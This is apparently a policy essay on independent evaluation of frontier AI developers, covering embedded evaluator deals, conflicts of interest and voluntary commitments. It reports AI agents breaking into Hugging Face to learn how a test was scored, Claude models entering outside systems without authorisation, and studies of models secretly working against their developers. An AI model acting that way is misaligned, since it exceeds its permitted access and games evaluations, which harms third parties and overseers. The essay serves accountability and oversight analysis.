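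Governments have concentrated on measurement. Their network of AI institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers several aspects of evaluation, including how to define its purpose and select suitable tests. AISI, the British member, expects that agreeing on methods will make evaluations easier to compare. If two laboratories tested Larkspur's model in the same way and got very different answers, at least one would have to explain its results. That would be a useful check on bias even if neither laboratory were fully independent.

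AEF-1 and the government guidance describe how to do an evaluation properly. The AI Assurance Levels, published in January 2026, grade how much trust the result deserves. The lowest of the four levels, AAL-1, is an audit of a system within a fixed period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The levels are part of a proposal for auditing developers' safety and security claims through deep access to confidential information. Its premise is that publishing more cannot settle those claims, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and require expert interpretation.

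The first embedded assessments at OpenAI last between six weeks and four months, and METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Some of these assessments go much deeper than an ordinary test of a finished model, but none is continuous, and all rely heavily on records that the company supplies.

### The September pledges and the five conditions

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give them similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

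The AI Evaluator Forum answered on 18 September with its open letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing, were among the signatories. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be meaningfully independent. Besides the limits on ownership, other business and payment described earlier, they must disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
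- A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact a report only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
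- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering findings, including by suing, and evaluators' funding must survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories called these conditions incomplete and wanted someone to standardise and enforce them. They also described embedded evaluation as an addition to wider public transparency and access for other researchers, which it could displace if treated as a substitute.

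Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

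The companies' replies and the sources' account can both be accurate, because a right to redact confidential information can give a company editorial control if the company decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

The companies were reasonably worried that an evaluator who learned how one developer trains its models could carry that knowledge to a competitor. One proposed remedy was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, but this would make private staff interviews impossible. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would do less damage, but it would use up a small supply of specialists faster and make it harder for one person to compare companies' practices.

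### Accenture, METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and safeguards and to assess whether models behave as intended. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The deal allows Accenture to evaluate other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

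The arrangement does not meet the letter's first condition, since Accenture has other business with Anthropic and helps companies and governments use AI. It is less clear whether the payment breaks the letter's terms. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but the letter prohibits only payment that depends on the findings, so it would allow a fixed fee. A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes to renew its contract. Anthropic told AFP that it was paying because the work was urgent and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

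METR's arrangement comes much closer to meeting the conditions. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object publicly to these redactions without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

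METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model itself). The letter allows an exception for customer data but not for architecture. The fifth condition requires only that outside evaluators be treated the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so excluding architecture would break it only if those assessors can see the architecture.

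METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, but those in the middle tier get less information. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

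A probationary period is reasonable for a company about to share confidential information with outsiders, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic, the company under review, decides whether SecureBio passes probation. A harsh review might earn Anthropic's respect, but SecureBio cannot know that in advance.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors have similar access, but they work for the state and banks cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access if it accepts the embarrassment.

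### OpenAI's first four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its promises under the accord developers had signed with the White House. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

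Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

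That last rule has some merit, because a casual remark may be wrong. But if the only evidence of a problem is what three engineers said, the public will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

The other assignments are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The two organisations plan to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can choose its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

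Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four assessors good choices and their work valuable, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's September promise. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI answers that norms for embedded assessment do not exist yet and that it published its terms partly to help create them.

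| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Uses its own funding, but accepts free access and usage | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it | Varies; Goodfire has taken investment from Anthropic |
| Range of expertise | One of several evaluators | One of several evaluators | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
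| Transparency | Publishes without approval; can contest redactions | Still unsettled when announced | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Keeps its funding, but could lose access | Could lose fees and other business | Could miss out on later phases |
| Employee-level access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Promised, with details unsettled | Partial; no Slack |

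METR's arrangement looks best in the table, but all of these terms are promises, and the organisations had only just begun work under them. METR's in-depth study of Anthropic, completed under an older agreement, gives a better idea of how such terms work in practice.

### METR's 11 weeks of Anthropic data

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build better models quickly enough, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Hardly anyone outside the company could have answered this, because much of the evidence concerned unreleased models.

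Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR scores for its internal models, figures on training and computing power, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. METR published its report on 5 November, and a translation appears in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

METR began with the rate at which Anthropic's models had improved on a combined set of benchmarks:

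acceleration = rate of improvement since October 2025 ÷ rate before October 2025

It estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the models had been gaining 10 points a year on some scale, they were now gaining about 19. Interviews and surveys suggested that AI tools were responsible for much of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of the company increasing its computing power faster. It also looked for a bottleneck that might halt the improvement within a year and found no sign of a significant one.

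METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times as fast. That range is wider than the statistical interval because it includes doubts about the measure itself. The benchmark index was Anthropic's own version of an outside index, and it favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

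The survey evidence was especially hard to interpret. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they had been right and nothing else had limited their work, the models would have been improving far more than twice as fast. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and faster coding does not help much if researchers then have to wait for experiments to finish.

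Access clearly improved the analysis. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who knew only about the public models could have argued that there had been one jump, not a lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR also reported that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. In a shorter study, METR might have stopped at one of its earlier views and published it with equal confidence.

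### Evidence the public could not see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR was free to publish its general conclusions about risk and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

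Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

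The second reason is serious, because a safety report would be self-defeating if every competitor could learn from it how to accelerate. But both reasons call for the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one decided a particular case. One way to find out would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could confirm METR's reading without publishing anything. The Forum's second condition, several evaluators who can disagree in public, would help here.

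The missing evidence also matters for Anthropic's own rules. The company's remaining commitments to delay cover models that double the pace of AI progress, among others. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Crossing it would not automatically require a pause, because those commitments also depend on what rivals are doing. McCandlish, who defended withholding the evidence, said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. He is also the company's responsible scaling officer, one of the two people who make the final decision on risk, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes in part. He therefore helps decide what the evidence means for the company's obligations.

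Under the Forum's conditions, Anthropic could have redacted material only through a time-limited process and only to protect a critical interest. The older agreement let it redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic's newer terms with METR are better as written because they limit redactions to narrow categories. Model architecture is one of those categories, so the next report may show whether the explanation for a speed-up counts as architecture and can be redacted.

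### Donors, former employers and job offers

METR does not charge for evaluations and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access and usage, according to METR's home page. It uses both for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than one project.

Critics have focused on less direct ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule does not fully address his objection, because it covers AI companies and their executives but not their investors.

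In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a broader version of the argument. He traced links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that directs much of its giving towards AI risk. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

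Bak-Coleman takes his test of independence from METR's own policy. An evaluator should list every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have materially less trust in the work. He thinks many would. He expects people to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and former employees have sold theirs, and he answers that he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions. In Cash and colleagues' terms, he is questioning the evaluators' legitimacy, which they can lose even if all their findings are correct.

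The argument does not show that a donor has ever changed a finding. METR has published conclusions unwelcome to a company it works with. In a May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording, and the company's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration. This is some evidence against capture, although one critical review cannot rule out gentler treatment elsewhere. A better test would give the same material to evaluators with and without such ties and compare their conclusions.

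### The gaps in AEF-1

After that first essay, people involved with the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In a second essay, published on 3 December, he argued that the standard had missed practices that other fields consider routine. He pointed out that the medical journal editors behind the rule on registering trials manage with a conflict-of-interest policy of about a page.

His strongest objection concerns timing. The checklist asks whether an evaluator works for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It does not ask about a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

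- One member of the METR team behind the November report on Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated one of the company's models.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the earlier job.

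The talks about jobs matter most, because someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the employer now. But METR disclosed this conflict in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist would have let METR leave it out. The example is good evidence of a gap in the standard, but it does little to show that METR hid anything.

It is also unclear which way the conflict of interest would have biased the evaluator. The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled could alarm regulators, but it might also have pleased investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

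Bak-Coleman's second objection is that section 2.2 only prohibits the company under test from controlling the evaluator, so OpenAI could in principle control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic. His example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire may also have a tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

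He also complains about relatives, friends and colleagues, about donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and about the hope of being invited back. A few more questions on the checklist could fix the first two. The last is much harder to fix, because any evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to keep the company happy, however it answers the questions. Examples include SecureBio at Anthropic and every assessor in OpenAI's first phase.

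### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

All three have criticised the terms that OpenAI then gave its new assessors, arguing that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

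The three have first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI deals with evaluators, but they also have a grievance against it. Their account of the negotiations is consistent with the limited terms that the company itself published. Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the researchers shared and what they were permitted to share.

Even a justified dismissal could make other employees cautious. An engineer who is unsure what she may tell an assessor will probably say less than the rules allow. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention employees who help them, though the fifth calls for candid private conversations with staff. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. For interviews to be candid, companies would also need to tell employees in writing what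 they can discuss and promise not to punish them for discussing it.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Most proposals for reform address funding first. Tech Policy Press published a plan for leading developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money.

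Suppose Larkspur and three rivals each paid $25 million a year into such a fund, and the fund paid the laboratory that tests Larkspur's models. The laboratory could publish a damning report without losing its fee. Larkspur could not easily punish the fund either, because withholding its share would be obvious and would leave three-quarters of the budget in place. But Larkspur could still refuse to let the laboratory test its models again. The fund might also do little for independence if the companies' own association appointed its managers, because evaluators might then hesitate to offend the whole industry instead of one company.

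Pooling therefore works better if someone other than the developer also assigns the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, and criticises current third-party assessments for relying on vendors that companies select. An accredited evaluator that Larkspur had not picked would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But Larkspur would have to open its systems to an organisation it did not trust. Companies have resisted giving such access even to evaluators they chose, and few would agree to an assigned one unless the law required it.

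A cooling-off period would deal with personal ties. A rule like the one at *PNAS* would bar people from evaluating a company that had employed them in the previous four years. A second rule could stop evaluators from joining a company for some time after they had assessed it. The first rule would have excluded the former OpenAI employee and, if it counted consulting, the former consultant. The second would have stopped the evaluator in job talks with Anthropic from moving there immediately.

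Excluding people with industry ties in the past four years would leave evaluators with less expertise. Many of the people who understand how companies train frontier models learned by working at one, and the field changes a lot in four years. An evaluator staffed entirely by people with no recent industry ties might be easier for a company to mislead. Barring evaluators from later jobs in the industry would also make the work less attractive, and AI companies pay far more than nonprofits do.

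The two main American cardiology societies use a compromise that could suit AI evaluation. When they write clinical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule at METR, someone in talks with Anthropic could explain how a training run works but would have no say in the conclusions. METR could still use that person's knowledge, and readers would have one less reason to doubt its findings. The rule would require few resources, and the Forum could add it to AEF-1 without asking any developer's permission.

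## How far companies follow expert norms

Companies have mostly followed the parts of expert norms that require little of them. Leading developers publish safety frameworks and describe what their models can do, but few show how they protect model weights from theft or let outsiders check their internal tests. Nearly all the evidence comes from documents the companies wrote, so it is a better measure of what they disclose than of what they do. Outside pressure can lead them to do more. The clearest example is the series of promises made after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though it is too early to say much about what those promises have achieved.

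### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

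The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average in that category was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

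Some of these scores are too generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. Other scores may be too harsh, because disclosing nothing counted as failure, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

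The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

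### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check because they required a published safety framework by a fixed date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline in February 2025. Ten had not publicly met every part of the commitment, and six got an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-. METR counted twelve signatories with a published framework that December, so some of the ten were merely late.

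*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning the text never mentioned it. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, weighted the criteria by importance, and two of them reviewed all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

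Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion, even though a young industry was bound to do badly against nuclear power. The gap between the best provisions and the median company was widest in governance, where the best provisions together scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most companies had not appointed a risk officer or an internal auditor, or had not said so, although doing this takes no new science. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together scored only 28%, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet.

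A company can score highly and still break its commitments. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, although it had committed to share evaluation results. It also weakened its commitments. In a February 2025 version of its framework, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

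The text that companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) lets them change their approach but requires them to explain the changes publicly. Anthropic met this requirement when it dropped its general promise to pause, publishing long explanations. xAI apparently did not meet it, as Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for its changes.

SaferAI has a conflict of its own, which it disclosed. It helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

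### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' practices as well as their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in areas such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

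The table puts the results beside those of the two earlier studies for some of the largest developers.

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Text of safety framework (2025) | Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
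| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The first study gave a full point for any adequate evidence of a loosely worded promise, while the second measured how completely a text met a demanding standard, so the lower scores in the second column do not mean that companies got worse. Rankings also depend on what each study counts. Meta scores just ahead of Google for the wording of its framework but well behind it on the index.

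Some of the index's findings are more useful than its grades. For the flagship models the index examined, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial like the one the invented company Larkspur had to run. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said its staff had already been using the model widely for some time when outsiders finished testing it. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause.

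The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official company reports are truthful. It tried to fill gaps with a survey, but only five of the nine companies replied. Companies can also earn credit for answering that survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the index partly measures agreement with campaigners. Two of the graders, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, have signed the scientists' statements on red lines. A reader who doubts the case for red lines might reasonably give the existential safety grades less weight than the finding about uplift trials.

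There is occasionally enough detail on record to compare a norm directly with practice, as with the time companies give evaluators. The evaluators' AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ultimately got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. These are only a few cases, but the accounts come from evaluators rather than the companies.

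### An experiment with a code of ethics

Even a company that sincerely adopts a norm needs its engineers to act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a written code of ethics helps them do so. The ACM is a large professional society for computing whose code includes duties to avoid harm and respect privacy. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem, and told some of them to consider the code first.

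Those participants' answers did not differ significantly from the others'. Murphy-Hill, then at NC State, told the university (2018) that the team was "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions.

News stories may have had more influence. Participants who knew of a real case of misconduct were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research. But there were very few participants, and people who follow such news may already have been more careful.

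The experiment on the ACM code tested general principles on individuals who faced no consequences, and it recorded only what they said they would do. A frontier safety policy is more specific, because it can name a test, a deadline and an official who must approve a release. Holden Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic came to build its filters against biological misuse suggests that such a rule can redirect work, which the ACM code did not do in the experiment. The comparison is loose, though, because his account has no control group.

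### Who can make a norm costly to ignore

Courts and regulators are not the only people who can penalise a company for ignoring a norm. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Pressure | Who acts | What they rely on | Documented AI case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ranking | Journalists, campaigners, job applicants | Company documents and survey answers | Some effect on disclosure |
| Staff | Employees who protest or resign | Inside knowledge | Yes |
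| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | Company disclosures, audits if they exist | No clear case |
| Insurance | Insurers | Applications for cover, claims, audits | No clear case |
| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | Contract terms, tests of the product | Yes, but against a company's limits |
| Incidents | Victims, officials, customers, the press | Whatever the company or the victim reveals | Yes |

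Rankings seem to be better at getting companies to disclose information than at getting them to show restraint. Five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time in late 2025, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The prospect of a poor grade may have persuaded them. But xAI did not answer the next survey and fell from fourth place to seventh, with no obvious effect on its business. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges did so while several groups were grading them.

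Staff know far more about their company than any outside grader does. CNBC (2026) reported that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, after researchers had left the company and spoken publicly about existential threats. He also promised that month to bring in embedded evaluators. The departures were probably one of several reasons.

Companies can also discourage staff from applying this pressure. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that it had punished the researchers for talking to evaluators.

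Proposals for using insurance are further along than the practice. Insurers have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a quick answer either way, and think that governments should require frontier developers who sell to them to carry explicit cover for AI-related harm. Larkspur would then have to buy a policy, and the insurer could demand an outside audit before quoting a price. (One of the authors' employers, the AI Underwriting Company, has an interest in such a market.)

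Insurance works less well for the very largest risks. If Larkspur's policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It would therefore have good reason to insist on precautions against fairly common accidents, but much less reason to insist on precautions against a catastrophe.

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write auditing requirements into their contracts, with the strictest terms for health and defence. But a large buyer can penalize a company for keeping a norm as well as for breaking one. In the best-known case so far, Anthropic lost its military contract because it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

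### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House accord

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether an incident could lead companies to follow expert norms when rankings had not. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked METR to help explain what had happened. CNBC reported that two METR employees and a contractor worked on the investigation and that METR took no payment for it.

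METR found in its August report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, so hiding the answer key more carefully would not have removed their main motive.

The investigation gave outsiders a far better account than they would normally get, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. No rule required the company to call in an investigator or limited its choice to approved ones, whereas an airline can't choose who investigates its crashes.

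Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outsiders' systems without authorisation, and Meta reported a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Super Intelligence" accord, a statement of about a page.

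It has four steps, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
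- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third step is much weaker than what evaluators have been seeking. It doesn't specify who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The auditor would also judge the controls by what the company intended them to do. Suppose Larkspur intends to block only the most obvious requests for help with a virus. An auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended, even if a slightly reworded question gets through every time.

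Enforcement is just as weak. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, noted on the day of the accord that its scope and enforcement were unclear.

The incidents visibly influenced at least one part of the text. The first step requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as models at three of the six had just done. Their influence on the auditing clause is harder to establish. Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators, and according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The White House also called the meeting to calm public fears about AI, when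 many communities were opposing new data centres.

### What the signatories have done since

Nearly ten weeks later, most of the public evidence of compliance comes from two companies. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, citing the accord. But both companies had announced plans for outside evaluators before they signed the accord, so they might well have done the same without it.

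Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable arrangements. They may be working on them privately, and the accord set no deadline. The signatories also agreed to meet and establish shared standards but do not seem to have published any.

Incidents appear to put the most pressure on the companies that have them. OpenAI, whose agents caused the worst damage, halted some of its work and opened parts of the company to outsiders. Meta also disclosed an incident but made fewer visible changes afterwards. Because this pressure depends on disclosure, a company that expects trouble may have a reason to say less about its next incident.

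The attention has also strengthened the evaluators, though less than the timing of METR's funding announcement suggests. METR said in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Most of those six months came before the break-in. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

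### Whether voluntary norms prepare the ground for law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary norms say the norms let companies and evaluators find out what works before a legislature makes it compulsory. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, expects companies and evaluators to find it very hard to settle terms by themselves, but he told CNBC that doing so was "a muscle worth developing in the interim".

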